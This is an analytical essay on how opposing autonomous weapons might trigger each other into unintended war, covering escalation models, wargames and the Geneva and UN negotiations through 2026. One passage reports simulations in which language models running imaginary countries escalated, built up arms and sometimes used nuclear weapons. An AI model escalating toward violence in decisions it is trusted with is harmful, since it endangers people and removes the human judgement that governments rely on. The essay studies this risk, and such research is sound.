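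This is a good objection, and it weakens the claim from "cannot be known" to "will be known badly". But probing a border to learn how an automatic battery responds could set it off. Watching may not reveal much either, because, as Sauer observes, nobody can tell from outside how far a weapon depends on human input. Two identical drones could behave the same way for months even if an officer was approving each move of only one of them.

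### Missiles are slower than trades

Altmann and Sauer imagine a severe political crisis in which both sides think war could break out. Their drone swarms are close together, and the control software has a split second to respond to signs of attack by evading, or perhaps by striking before its own swarm is destroyed. A glint of sun mistaken for a rocket flame, a sudden move by the other side or a simple malfunction could then start the shooting. They insist that this is more than theory, citing the fly book's runaway price and the flash crash as proof that interacting algorithms do get out of control.

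Markets are a doubtful guide here because missiles, unlike trades, take time to arrive. An anti-ship missile flying at 300 metres a second needs 100 seconds to cover 30 kilometres. If each side in the two-system model waited for the other's missiles to land before replying, a round trip would take 200 seconds. The exchange would then pass 100 times its starting level after 43 minutes instead of 26 seconds, which would leave time to alert a minister. A battery can also fire each missile only once, whereas high-frequency traders in 2010 could pass the same contracts back and forth thousands of times.

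The flight time need not slow escalation much, because neither side has to wait for a hit before replying. A radar can detect a launch almost at once, and software can order a reply while the first missile is still in the air. Both sides could therefore launch most of their missiles in the first minute, and the missiles would arrive over the next few minutes. The distances are also shorter in Altmann and Sauer's scenario. Two swarms 500 metres apart that close at a combined 50 metres a second meet in 10 seconds.

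Because ammunition is limited, the spiral ends when the launchers are empty, unless it has already spread to other units that can still fire. It spread this way in the strait, when the anti-ship battery down the coast fired because it had lost a data link.

ECFR notes that cyberspace has no physical limits to slow a fight down, and Defense One published a step-by-step example of how one might escalate there. Country A breaks into Country B's networks to steal information. B's defences automatically trace the intrusion and attack A's computers, and A's defences do the same in return. As the attacks increase, they cross preset thresholds, and each side's software widens its retaliation to new networks. The theft has then escalated into a cyber war, perhaps without any human action since the initial break-in.

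Code can be copied freely, so this exchange wouldn't end because one side ran out of ammunition. But it depends on both countries having defences that counterattack automatically, a practice known as "hacking back". Velez-Green wrote in 2015 that tracing an attack and striking back was extremely challenging, and that the United States neither had such a policy nor expected to adopt one.

### Whether anyone could stop it in time

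Scharre measures the damage an autonomous system could do by how dangerous its task is and how much time passes between the system starting to go wrong and a person correcting it. An interaction effect lengthens that time because a supervisor who looks for a malfunction won't find one, a point Scharre doesn't dwell on. The sensors are right, the software is following its rules, and the screen shows a weapon defending itself successfully.

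During the Cold War, officers usually had time to check an alarm twice. Altmann and Sauer put the warning at 10 to 30 minutes for ballistic missiles and several hours for bombers. Scharre lists cases besides Petrov's in which they needed that time. In 1979 somebody left a training tape in an American warning computer, and officers thought a Soviet attack was under way until radar data showed otherwise. In 1980 a faulty chip produced a warning of 2,200 Soviet missiles, and President Carter's national security adviser was about to tell him when the military realised the warning was false. In 1995 President Yeltsin conferred with his commanders about a rocket that turned out to be carrying Norwegian instruments to study the northern lights.

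A person can sometimes intervene with only seconds to spare. Scharre also recounts an attack in Serbia on 17 April 1999, during the air campaign over Kosovo, when an American F-15E crew launched a guided weapon at coordinates that were supposed to contain an early-warning radar. The picture from the weapon's camera became clear 12 seconds before impact and showed what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the weapons officer steered the weapon into an empty field.

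The officer's intervention was easier than stopping a flash war would be, because he controlled the only weapon involved and could recognize the church. An officer in the strait would have to judge the exchange as a whole, then risk ceasing fire while the enemy's weapons were still shooting. Defense One described this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would gain if both stopped, but each does worse if it stops alone. The first country to give up hacking back is exposed to any country that continues.

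The dilemma is less severe than this suggests, because in the two-system model one side can end a spiral by restraining its replies without stopping them altogether. Its engineers can program this restraint in advance, so it doesn't depend on an officer's courage. However, an enemy who discovers a cap on the replies could launch a larger attack than the cap allows for.

Human intervention may even make things worse. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that it did in 2010, when investors deepened the fall by selling parts of their holdings. This is consistent with the official account of the five-second halt, because the halt applied to everyone at once.

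Shared brakes work rather well in financial markets. Scharre reports that rapid price drops trip a handful of circuit breakers (automatic trading halts) on an average trading day, and that more than 1,000 tripped on one day in August 2015. Scharre, like Altmann and Sauer, treats the continuing small crashes as a warning. The crashes do show that runaway interactions are common wherever many fast programs compete, but also that they are usually harmless when something stops them early. The technology for a similar brake between opposing militaries is not especially hard, but whether they could agree on one is a diplomatic question.

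### From a skirmish to a war

Many border shootings, mid-air collisions and boat sinkings have not led to war. Leaders who want to avoid a war can call a clash an accident, apologise and pay for the damage. A clash between machines should be easier to excuse than most, because no one is killed.

An incident in June 2019 supports this view. Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz, and President Trump said he called off a retaliatory strike because it might have killed about 150 people, which he thought disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. The absence of a pilot made restraint easier. People made all the decisions and had hours to do so, but leaders would face the same kind of political choice after a machine-speed clash.

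Altmann and Sauer worry about the opposite effect, that uncrewed weapons make it politically easier to use force, especially for democracies, because they keep soldiers out of danger. Swarms add to the temptation to attack first because they are cheap and hard to defend against. Altmann and Sauer mention wargames that confirmed a link between uncrewed systems and a greater risk of states using force.

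Both effects can be real. Fewer dead soldiers would make each clash less likely to become a war, but making force easier to use would make clashes more frequent. If uncrewed weapons halved the chance that a given clash grows into a war but tripled the number of clashes, the overall risk of war would rise by half. If clashes only doubled, the risk would stay the same. Nobody knows the real figures, so it is too early to say whether automation raises or lowers the risk of war.

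Calling an attack an accident is by itself weak evidence that it was one, because a government that had attacked on purpose would say the same. The other side can't check the claim by looking at the weapon, for the reason Sauer gave. ECFR adds that without a pilot, it's harder to establish even whose weapon it was. Still, a government can back up its apology by doing something a real attacker would be reluctant to do, such as pulling its ships back.

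The claim about leaders is most convincing when both sides already expect an attack, as in the crisis Altmann and Sauer describe, and when the weapons threaten something a government can't risk losing. Altmann and Sauer point out that swarms could attack nuclear launchers, command posts or antennas. Even if such an attack had little chance of disarming a nuclear power, the possibility would make both sides more nervous. Leaders could more easily dismiss a skirmish between patrol drones over open sea.

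Some writers use "flash war" for a crisis in which leaders themselves make the fatal choice. Price, Walker and Wiley (2018), three American officers writing in the military journal *PRISM*, open with a fictional history in which US and Chinese leaders authorise a limited nuclear exchange on 17 May 2024. In the story, neither side had deployed fully autonomous weapons, and nobody is sure afterwards what caused the exchange. The story shows why a rule that covers only autonomous weapons might miss part of the problem, although it is not evidence that this could happen.

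No one can reliably estimate the probability of the whole chain. If each of the five claims has an 80 percent chance of being true and they are independent, the conclusion has about a 33 percent chance. At 50 percent each, it has about 3 percent. But the claims aren't independent, and the answer also depends on how many crises there are. Scharre recalls that NASA's working engineers put the chance of losing a space shuttle at around 1 in 100 per flight, while its managers put it at around 1 in 100,000. The engineers turned out to be much closer. A general's risk estimate for a weapon that has never been used against the opposing system deserves at least as much suspicion as the managers' estimate.

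### Wargames and simulations

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Wong and colleagues, describes a wargame run by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Players commanded simulated forces and could choose how much autonomy to give them. The main result, as Sauer quotes it, was that players set their forces "on 'full auto' to signal resolve", and in one case this led to escalation they hadn't wanted, because systems in autonomous mode used force in a situation nobody had anticipated.

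The exercise is useful evidence about people because it suggests that commanders might increase autonomy during a crisis as a threat, as they might put bombers on alert. This weakens the objection that they always prefer to keep control. The exercise is much weaker evidence about machines, because no real control software fought other control software and the machines' behaviour depended on what the people running the game thought plausible. A single case in a single exercise also can't show how often such escalation would occur. By Sauer's description, the escalation began when one side's systems met something unexpected, which could have happened even if the other side's systems weren't automatic.

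More recent experiments have put language models in charge of imaginary countries. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi, Reuel and colleagues (2024) had the same model run all eight countries in each simulation. Once per simulated day for 14 days, the countries chose from a list of actions that ranged from diplomatic visits to nuclear strikes, and a separate model described the consequences. All five models tested escalated to some degree, in ways that were hard to predict. The countries tended to build up arms against each other, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

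Those models are now several generations old. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London set newer ones against each other as the leaders of rival nuclear powers. In nearly all of his 21 games, at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon.

In both experiments, each model responded to what the others did, but the models took turns. However long a model needed to choose, its opponent waited, so nothing could happen too fast for a person to intervene. The experiments tested the models' strategic judgment, and their results bear on whether a government should take a language model's advice in a crisis. They have little bearing on an air-defence battery, which has no strategy and fires when its threshold is crossed. The models also knew only what the researchers' text told them, and may have treated the exercise as fiction, where nuclear crises often end with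 the weapons being used.

A military demonstration came closer to machine speed but simulated only one side's actions. Sauer describes a simulated attack on a warship that the chief of staff of the US Air Force presented at the Dubai Airshow in 2019. A satellite spotted the ship, and the data went to aircraft and command posts and then to an American destroyer. Machines handled every step except the decision to fire. The ship was only a target, so the demonstration, like the test range in the two-system model, could show how quickly one side would act but not what two such sides would do to each other.

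A direct test of the flash-war argument would need two teams to write control software for opposite sides of the same simulated strait without seeing each other's work. Researchers would run the two programs against each other thousands of times, starting each run with a small incident such as a stray drone, and count how often the incident escalated. They could then add a delay before each response, or a person who can halt one side, and see how much the count changed. The experiment would measure amplification, which is now a guess, but it would leave open how closely the simulated weapons resembled real ones.

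### What would count as evidence from a war

Real fighting could provide better evidence than any simulation, but investigators would have to check whether the opposing systems responded to each other without waiting for a person. When two drones fight, a person still decides each response if a pilot chooses every target and the software only steers the drone for the last few hundred metres.

Reports of drones hunting other drones over Ukraine need the same scrutiny. To confirm an interaction effect, investigators would need to show that both weapons selected their own targets and that each was responding to the other. That would require records from both sides, which neither is likely to share while the war continues.

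Such a clash would also be weak evidence of how wars start, because Russia and Ukraine were already fighting. A fight would be better evidence of machine-speed escalation if it spread within minutes to places or kinds of target that neither command had chosen to attack.

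## The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, 2014 to 2026

Diplomats first discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) in May 2014, at an informal meeting of experts in Geneva. They held two more informal meetings, in April 2015 and April 2016, before setting up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). Governments spent much of this time discussing what an autonomous weapon is and whether it could comply with international humanitarian law (IHL). A few researchers also wanted them to discuss war between states, though not all of these researchers were worried about the same danger.

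### Instability and interaction, 2014 to 2016

In November 2014 the CCW's parties were about to decide whether to hold another round of talks. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems at the United Nations*, Horowitz, Scharre and Sayler (2014) urged them to continue, partly because these weapons might affect strategic stability. They wrote that autonomous weapons could affect "crisis dynamics", particularly where a state fears that an opponent will try to deny it "situational awareness", or knowledge of what is happening around its forces.

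The paper does not spell out the mechanism. Presumably a government that expects to lose its radars and data links at the start of a war has a reason to shoot first, or to let its weapons operate autonomously once the links are gone. Leaders would make both choices. The paper does not use the word "escalation" or mention the idea of two systems reacting to each other.

The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), which four academics founded in 2009, worried more specifically about how opposing systems would interact. Altmann, one of the founders, had been writing about rapid action and reaction between opponents since 2004. ICRAC's chairman, the roboticist Noel Sharkey, argued that nobody can predict what will happen when two sides' machines meet and each runs a program the other side has never seen. His argument would hold even if neither machine had a fault.

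Most of the other early contributions were closer to the CNAS paper. At the 2015 meeting's session on security, the international-relations scholar Jean-Marc Rickli discussed how autonomous weapons would affect strategic stability and how armed groups might use them. In 2016, UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, published *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, which drew on Perrow's theory of normal accidents. The study dealt mainly with accidents a military might have with its own equipment, though the theory extends easily to two militaries whose weapons affect each other.

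A delegate who attended all three meetings could therefore have heard at least three different ideas of the security problem. The first two were that leaders might start wars more readily and that complicated weapons might go wrong. The third, which is harder to explain to a minister, was that two sides' weapons might trigger each other.

### What governments agreed in 2016 and 2019

Ambassador Michael Biontino of Germany chaired the April 2016 meeting, which led to two documents. UNODA explains that the chair reported on the discussion in his personal capacity, while the recommendations for further work required consensus.

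In their recommendations, delegates listed topics for a future expert group to consider. Alongside definitions, IHL and ethics, they included effects on regional and global stability, effects on the threshold for armed conflict, and the risk of an arms race. This was probably the high point for security concerns in the Geneva talks. Still, none of these topics explicitly covered two weapons reacting to each other. The threshold for conflict concerns leaders' decisions, and an arms race concerns what states build. "Stability" is broad enough to include such interactions, but nobody had to agree that it did.

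The GGE's agenda for 2019 still had an item on "humanitarian and international security challenges". The eleven guiding principles that the group agreed that year contain much less about security. They deal with three of the four causes of harm in the strait:

- For malfunction, states should assess and reduce risks when they design, test and deploy a weapon.
- For misuse, humans remain responsible, and weapons operate within a responsible chain of command.
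- For deception, states should consider safeguards against hacking and false data.

None of the principles covers how opposing military AI systems might react to each other. They use the word "interaction" only for interaction between humans and machines.

The GGE had dropped stability, the threshold for conflict and the arms race. It kept proliferation and the risk that terrorists might acquire the weapons, which were roughly the security topics that each state could handle by itself. A state can guard its own stockpile and watch its exports, but it can't do much about an arms race without talking to its rival.

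One likely reason is that principles about international humanitarian law restate duties governments had already accepted, so they were easy to agree to. A sentence on stability would have raised the question of whose weapons were destabilising.

However, the security topics never formally left the group's agenda. The mandate for 2023 still required the GGE to adhere to the 2016 recommendations, which is hard to square with the view, attributed to some states by Blanchard and Goussac, that security is outside the GGE's remit. That view may reflect the group's usual practice more than its mandate.

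Meanwhile, the parties argued mostly about legal form. In December 2021 the Sixth Review Conference failed to open treaty negotiations, and Human Rights Watch primarily blamed Russia, the United States, India and Israel. The United States proposed two years of work on a voluntary code of conduct, and Portugal suggested a compendium of how existing international humanitarian law applies. The conference agreed only to ten days of talks in 2022, subject to funding.

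### Pakistan's "spiral of reprisals"

Pakistan tried to bring security back into the talks in March 2023. Its *Proposal for an international legal instrument on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2023) starts from the CCW's preamble, in which the parties express a desire to contribute to détente, end the arms race and build confidence among states. Pakistan concluded that the military and security dimensions of these weapons were "both relevant and essential" to the GGE's work. This is a good argument, because a treaty whose preamble mentions détente can hardly exclude the subject of accidental war.

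According to the paper, a state that can fight without losing soldiers will find it easier to start a war, and the weapons may also tempt it to strike pre-emptively. Either could lead to escalation that nobody intended or could control, and in a crisis could produce "a spiral of reprisals, perpetuating or expanding the conflict".

Pakistan named escalation, which the GGE's principles do not. It is less clear that Pakistan named interaction between opposing systems, because a reprisal is ordinarily a government's decision. Pakistan was also describing an "asymmetric" contest, in which one side has autonomous weapons and the other suffers their effects, and Altmann and Sauer say their mechanism would not operate in such a contest. Pakistan did mention speed, but in a different paragraph, where it argued that faster action makes a weapon's behaviour harder to predict. A sympathetic reader could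 combine the two paragraphs into a description of a flash war, but Pakistan did not do so itself.

The gap is wider in the rules that Pakistan proposed. Pakistan wanted the instrument to "cater to security dimensions", but each prohibition it listed describes a single weapon. The rules would ban any autonomous weapon that lacks human control over the decision to use force, cannot tell civilians from combatants, causes unnecessary suffering, cannot take precautions to protect civilians, causes excessive civilian harm, or has effects that people cannot adequately predict, understand and explain. A reviewer could apply nearly all of these tests to one state's weapon without knowing anything about an opposing state's systems.

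The requirement of human control might still prevent the fight in the strait by removing the weapons, depending on what counts as control over the decision. If an officer has exercised control by switching the battery to automatic that morning, the ban does not cover the battery. If a person has to decide on each shot, the ban would cover A's battery and also most of the automatic defences that navies rely on against missiles, so it would be hard to persuade states to accept it.

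For weapons that pass these tests, Pakistan proposed limits on operating time and area, human approval before a weapon changes its targets, and a way for a person to interrupt it at any stage. A person who intervened quickly enough could end an exchange in which opposing weapons were reacting to each other.

Pakistan's discussion of options does include measures between states, such as restraint in military doctrine and "trust and confidence-building among States", but neither of these appears among the specific rules. Part of the reason may be that Pakistan thought confidence-building measures made sense only as a complement to binding law, which the GGE could not agree on. That July, Pakistan took its broader argument to the Conference on Disarmament.

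The GGE finished its 2023 work in May. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* (2023) highlights the group's conclusion, a familiar one, that states must comply with international law throughout a weapon's life cycle.

### The case for keeping to IHL

The United States and Russia both preferred that approach, for somewhat different reasons. Russia argued in a 2019 working paper that existing law was sufficient. In 2023 the United States and several allies submitted draft articles on autonomous weapons, whose title referred to measures "on the basis of international humanitarian law".

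Neither the United States nor Russia had moved much by September 2026, when the CCW's parties met to prepare for the next Review Conference. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of that meeting, records the American delegate praising the GGE for taking on "cutting-edge issues in IHL" and asking for more time to clarify how IHL rules apply to these weapons. The Russian delegate saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and thought autonomous weapons could help reduce harm. Russia accepted that human control was important but wanted each state to choose its own forms of it. The American position leads to more detailed guidance on IHL and the Russian one to very little guidance of any kind, but neither leads to a discussion of how two sides' weapons might react to each other.

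The two delegates did not explain why they left escalation out, but their choice is defensible. All the parties already accept IHL in some form, and their lawyers know how to argue about it. To discuss escalation, militaries would have to talk about how their weapons respond to an attack, which they have strong reasons to hide. The GGE also had only 30 days of formal meetings over three years, and it barely finished with IHL. Its members can't agree on the word "predictability", so they are unlikely to agree on deterrence.

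The Geneva text covers only part of the problem, which is sensible as long as another forum covers the rest. The danger is that governments will treat the text as the complete rules for autonomous weapons.

States also seem to have used the word "security" in two senses. Japan called for balanced discussions that consider "both humanitarian and security considerations", and India said that states "inhabit different security realities". Both seem to have meant that states need weapons to defend themselves, whereas Pakistan had meant that the weapons could start wars. A future mandate could therefore mention security without addressing the risk of war that Pakistan raised.

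### From the rolling text to the September elements

In 2024 the chair of the GGE on LAWS, in den Bosch, suggested a "rolling text", a draft that he revised as the talks went on. The words "escalation", "stability" and "interaction" do not appear in the version of 18 December 2025. "Security" appears once, in a sentence that encourages states to exchange their practices on legal reviews, "bearing in mind national security considerations". The word is used there only as a reason for states to limit what they share.

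UNODA (2026) lists three more drafts before the final report: a rolling text of 5 June, a draft report of 7 July and a revised draft of 3 September. The July draft set the strictest requirements for how a weapon functions. According to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), it required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, as well as testing in "realistic and variable operational environments". The ICRC urged states to keep all of these requirements.

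The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) shows that on 3 September in den Bosch presented a draft from which he had already removed one contested paragraph. Austria regretted losing the paragraph, which it said had dealt with manufacturing, among other things. Some delegations would not accept "shall" in it because the word sounded like treaty language, and in den Bosch feared that "should" would weaken duties that states already had. He had also softened a clause on understanding a weapon. He said the new wording ensured only that the weapon "can be understood", because understanding is "difficult to ensure". Switzerland called the draft a minimum basis, and Brazil warned that further dilution would be untenable.

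Delegations then weakened the text further. On the afternoon of Friday 4 September, the chair, Robert in den Bosch, stopped the clock, a diplomatic custom that lets a meeting run past its deadline, and the talks ended in the early hours of the next day. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the text lost its references to design and development, to ethical considerations, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on changes. Austria complained to the preparatory meeting that a few delegations, which it did not name, had brought in fundamental changes at the last minute.

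Brazil told the same meeting that every previous version of the rolling text had included reliability and predictability. The July draft contained both words, but the December version contained neither. Brazil also said that the final version fell short of recognising the existing prohibition on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit.

Another change has had less attention but matters more for escalation. The December text called for human judgement and control to ensure compliance with "international law, in particular IHL". Human Rights Watch says that the final version narrows the scope to IHL alone, while in den Bosch described the requirement as compliance with the international law "applicable in armed conflict". "International law" includes the UN Charter's rules on when a state may use force at all, so a lawyer could have argued from the December wording that human control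 must be good enough to keep a weapon from starting an unlawful war. On either account, the final wording no longer supports that argument, because it covers only how a war is fought.

Nobody seems to have objected on those grounds. At the preparatory meeting, Brazil, Cuba, Mexico and Panama listed what they found missing from the adopted text, including predictability, traceability, ethics, bias and clearer guidance on human control. None of them mentioned escalation, which is unsurprising because the drafts had not covered it.

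### Would the September elements cover the strait?

Whether the elements apply to the weapons in the strait depends first on whether those weapons fit the characterisation of an autonomous weapon. According to a United Nations transcript of 4 September, in den Bosch stated for the record before the adoption that the characterisation depends on what a system can do, regardless of its purpose or primary function. A system may fall outside it if the people planning an attack have chosen a particular group of targets, such as one formation, but falls inside it if they have chosen only a category and the system picks targets within that category.

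State A's shore battery would therefore count, although it is defensive. So would State B's loitering munitions, which hit any radar that has just guided a missile. B's patrol drones probably would not, because they only jammed and scattered, and it is doubtful that jamming a radar counts as engaging a target with a weapon. Yet their reaction made the battery fire, so a rule that covers only weapons can miss a system that contributes to escalation.

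The requirement for human control may not address what happened in the strait, because the elements tie control to compliance with the law and the shots were mostly lawful. Several delegations also read the requirement loosely. Italy said that people may exercise judgement and control "directly or indirectly", and Türkiye said the text should not be read as requiring constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. Under that reading, the engineers and commanders who set the battery's responses months earlier may already have exercised control. A person chose each setting, but the trouble came from how the settings combined.

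Türkiye added that the paragraph on mission parameters did not preclude autonomous functions within limits that a human had authorised beforehand, "including for self-protection and navigation". This bears directly on the flash-war problem, though Türkiye probably did not intend it to. The fight in the strait began with self-protection, which sounds uncontroversial. B's drones jammed the radar to protect themselves, and A's battery fired to protect A.

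### Measures that could slow an exchange by accident

The December text spells out measures on limits, testing and deactivation, although the July draft's provisions on testing went further. In den Bosch told the preparatory meeting that the elements adopted in September specify how people exercise control and include measures for doing so, but he didn't list them. Panama thought some of the practical guidance had been dropped. Judging the September elements by the December wording therefore probably overstates what they could do about opposing systems reacting to each other.

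| Measure in the December 2025 text | How it could slow the exchange in the strait | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on the number of engagements | The battery stops after a set number of replies until a person renews its permission | Each state picks its own number |
| Limit on duration | The exchange ends when the permitted time runs out | One hour has room for 1,800 round trips of two seconds |
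| Limit on area | Loitering munitions can't follow radars into new places | A's two batteries never move, and each can fire inside its own area |
| No significant change to mission parameters without a human | A system can't learn to reply harder during the fight | A fixed multiplier of 1.2 already produces the spiral |
| Timely deactivation, or self-destruction | One side's multiplier falls to zero | Someone has to notice in time, and that side then has no defence |
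| Realistic simulations in testing | Engineers could see the spiral if the simulated enemy reacts | A simulated enemy that always attacks in the same way may satisfy the clause |

The limit on engagements looks the most useful. Suppose A's battery may reply five times before a person has to renew its permission, and each reply counts as one engagement. In the two-system model, with both multipliers at 1.2, the exchange stops after ten seconds at about six times its starting level, instead of passing 100 times after 26 seconds. B doesn't have to adopt the same limit, or even know about it. But if A's commanders set the limit at 50, the battery will probably run out of missiles first, and A will still have complied. The commanders also have a good reason to choose a high number, because a battery limited to five replies can't respond to a sixth missile until a person renews its permission.

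The drafters wanted users to be able to anticipate and control a weapon's effects. They were not thinking about escalation between opposing AI systems. The stated purpose of the clause on a defined perimeter is to minimise harm to civilians, so a commander applying it in an empty stretch of sea could reasonably set very loose limits.

Deactivation has a similar problem. The December text asks that people can deactivate the weapon "in a timely manner and/or" that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. Because of the "and/or", a state could give its loitering munitions a self-destruct timer and no off switch. The text also sets no time limit for "timely". An operator would have to deactivate a weapon flying towards the wrong building before it arrives. To stop two opposing systems reacting to each other, an officer would have to act within the first few exchanges, while the screen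 still shows the system working well. On 4 September Human Rights Watch (2026) urged delegates to retain both the ability to deactivate a weapon and the assurance that only a human can change its target and mission parameters. After the adoption, France listed the limits on a system changing its own mission parameters among the points still needing work, along with the technical characteristics of testing.

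That last point is unfortunate, because testing is how a state could learn the most on its own. Given the word "variable" in the July draft, A's engineers might have tested their battery against an enemy that changes its behaviour. They could then have found the point at which their own multiplier becomes dangerous, without knowing B's secrets.

### Predictability would not have been enough

Campaigners were upset about losing predictability, and they were right to be where civilians are concerned. Keeping it would have done less to prevent escalation than one might expect. In the two-system model, both systems are perfectly predictable, and the spiral happens because each always responds with exactly 1.2 times what it received.

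The clauses concern whether a weapon's own side can anticipate what it will do, not whether the opposing side can. If A could also predict B's system, A might avoid setting it off. But neither the July draft nor the December text calls for B to explain its weapons to A, and B would be reluctant to do so anyway.

The loss of traceability may matter more for relations between states. If A kept good records of what its battery detected and why it fired, its government could use them after a clash to support its claim that nobody had ordered an attack. B might not believe the records, but they would be better evidence than an apology alone. The December text requires states to investigate and report incidents internally, but only those that may involve violations of IHL, so it would not cover a lawful clash that nearly started a war.

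The December text comes closest to addressing machine-speed escalation where it says states should reduce the risk of "unintended engagements" through clear interfaces, guidance and training. In American military usage, where the phrase is common, this means attacks on people or things that the commanders did not mean to target. The Patriot that hit the Tornado would be an example. In the strait, the commanders did not intend the war, but every weapon hit the kind of target they had told it to hit.

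Even the ICRC's proposed improvements would not address this problem. The ICRC wants states to use autonomous weapons only against objects that are military "by nature", such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. Its reasoning is sound, since a bus that carries soldiers in the morning may carry schoolchildren in the afternoon, while a warship's military character doesn't change. But radars and warships are what A and B hit in the strait. The rule would do a lot for civilians but still permit attacks on the objects that a government close to war is most anxious to protect. A rule meant only to prevent escalation might instead prohibit attacks on early-warning radars, for instance. That is no reason to reject the ICRC's rule, but it shows that protecting civilians and preventing escalation are very different problems.

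The September elements do poorly on the three questions. The drafts behind them name neither escalation nor interaction between opposing systems, and nothing in the complaints about the final version or in den Bosch's account of it suggests that delegates added either. The text contains no measure aimed at mutual reaction. It deserves partial credit for limits on engagements and for deactivation, to the extent that these survived, because a careful state could use them to stop an exchange, though a careless one could comply without doing so.

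### The Seventh Review Conference

The Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 and ran into the early hours of Saturday 21 November. The GGE had asked it to endorse the elements and decide by consensus how the work should continue. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states that supported negotiating a treaty, including 70 of the CCW's parties, a majority of its membership. Just before the conference, Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots jointly asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a new protocol.

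Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) formally proposed negotiations, but the proposal failed. The parties agreed instead to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reports that the conference's Swiss president said some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate".

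The verb "elaborate" was less new than the press suggested, since the 2021 conference had also used it in its instructions to the group. The group was then told to elaborate "possible measures" and is now told to elaborate an instrument, which is some progress, though slow. Anews reports that the experts will also recommend what legal nature the instrument should have, including whether it should become a binding protocol.

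Accounts of who resisted binding rules differ slightly. RTS named the United States and Russia. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which draws on Reuters, adds Israel and reports that around 100 states favoured binding rules. Campaigners quoted by AP blamed Russia most for the week's obstruction. Türkiye had also told the GGE in September that its work should not form the basis of a binding instrument. Because the CCW decides by consensus, any one of these states could have blocked binding rules.

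Singapore had given a better argument for waiting at the preparatory meeting. It said that a treaty would hardly be effective if the states with the most capable weapons refused to join. This is debatable for civilian protection, because a treaty can influence states that don't join and would at least restrain its members. The argument is stronger for escalation between major powers whose weapons react to each other. If Russia and the United States both stay out, a treaty would not directly restrain an exchange between their weapons.

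The reported terms of the new mandate do not exclude security questions. Any state can propose a paragraph on escalation, citing the preamble, as Pakistan did, or the 2016 list of topics. But the group will start from a set of elements built around IHL, and the conference president described the group's task as clarifying which weapons states can prohibit under IHL and which they can regulate. Any new subject would also need the agreement of the states that resisted binding rules on civilian protection, and there is little sign that they want one.

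The most promising opening may come from the United States. At the preparatory meeting, its delegate proposed technical subgroups and voluntary exchanges between states about how they apply IHL to autonomous weapons, and described the exchanges as a confidence-building measure. Under the exchanges as proposed, state B would learn how state A's lawyers review a battery, but not how the battery responds to jamming. A technical subgroup could still take up the limit on engagements without anyone having to call it arms control, since its members would only need to discuss how many times a weapon should be able to respond before a person has to check.

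## The General Assembly and the Conference on Disarmament

In July 2023, four months after its working paper for the GGE, Pakistan made its case to the Conference on Disarmament in a paper numbered CD/2334. Pakistan called the CCW's treatment of security "largely incidental" and warned of "automating escalation". It also asked the Conference to add an agenda item on the subject.

"Automating escalation" comes closer to describing a flash war than the "spiral of reprisals" in Pakistan's earlier paper, because an automated response, unlike a government's reprisal, does not need anyone to order it. The phrase is still ambiguous, because it could also describe a war in which one side's software escalates and a general on the other side approves every reply.

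The proposal fit the Conference's agenda, which already includes the prevention of nuclear war, but the Conference's members decide by consensus. Two years later, in a 2025 submission to the UN Secretary-General, Pakistan repeated the request (citing the proposal as CD/2397) and suggested that a subsidiary body or ad hoc group study how military AI affects stability and then negotiate concrete measures. Pakistan considers the consensus rule an advantage because it protects every member's vital security interests. The rule also allows any member that is satisfied with its own automated defences to keep the item off the agenda.

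No single state can block a decision in the General Assembly, which has passed two series of resolutions, one on autonomous weapons and one on military AI in general.

### The resolutions on autonomous weapons

An Assembly resolution begins with a preamble, where members set out their reasons and concerns. In the numbered operative paragraphs that follow, they request, encourage or decide something. States negotiate both parts but assign work only in the operative paragraphs.

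According to the United Nations, Russia objected to the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons, 78/241 of 2023, arguing that it would undermine the CCW. That resolution led to a 2024 report by the Secretary-General, A/79/88. The second resolution, 79/62, set up talks in New York in 2025. Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* describes these talks as the first to include all states.

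The third is the UN General Assembly's resolution 80/57, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), which passed by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. It mentions escalation once, in the preamble, where the members express concern about the effects of these weapons on peace and security, including an arms race, worse conflicts and humanitarian crises, miscalculation, a lower threshold for conflict, escalation and proliferation. They give no cause for any of these, so a delegate can vote for that sentence whether they fear malfunctions, reckless leaders or opposing systems setting each other off.

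The resolution has four operative paragraphs. In the first, the Assembly encourages further exchanges on the weapons from several perspectives, including security. In the next two, it stresses the need to address the weapons in the context of the CCW's objectives, and calls on the CCW's parties to finish the GGE's elements "with a view to future negotiations". In the last, it puts the topic on the following year's agenda. The Assembly therefore expressed concern about escalation but sent the practical work to a group in which, according to Blanchard and Goussac, most states think security should be handled elsewhere.

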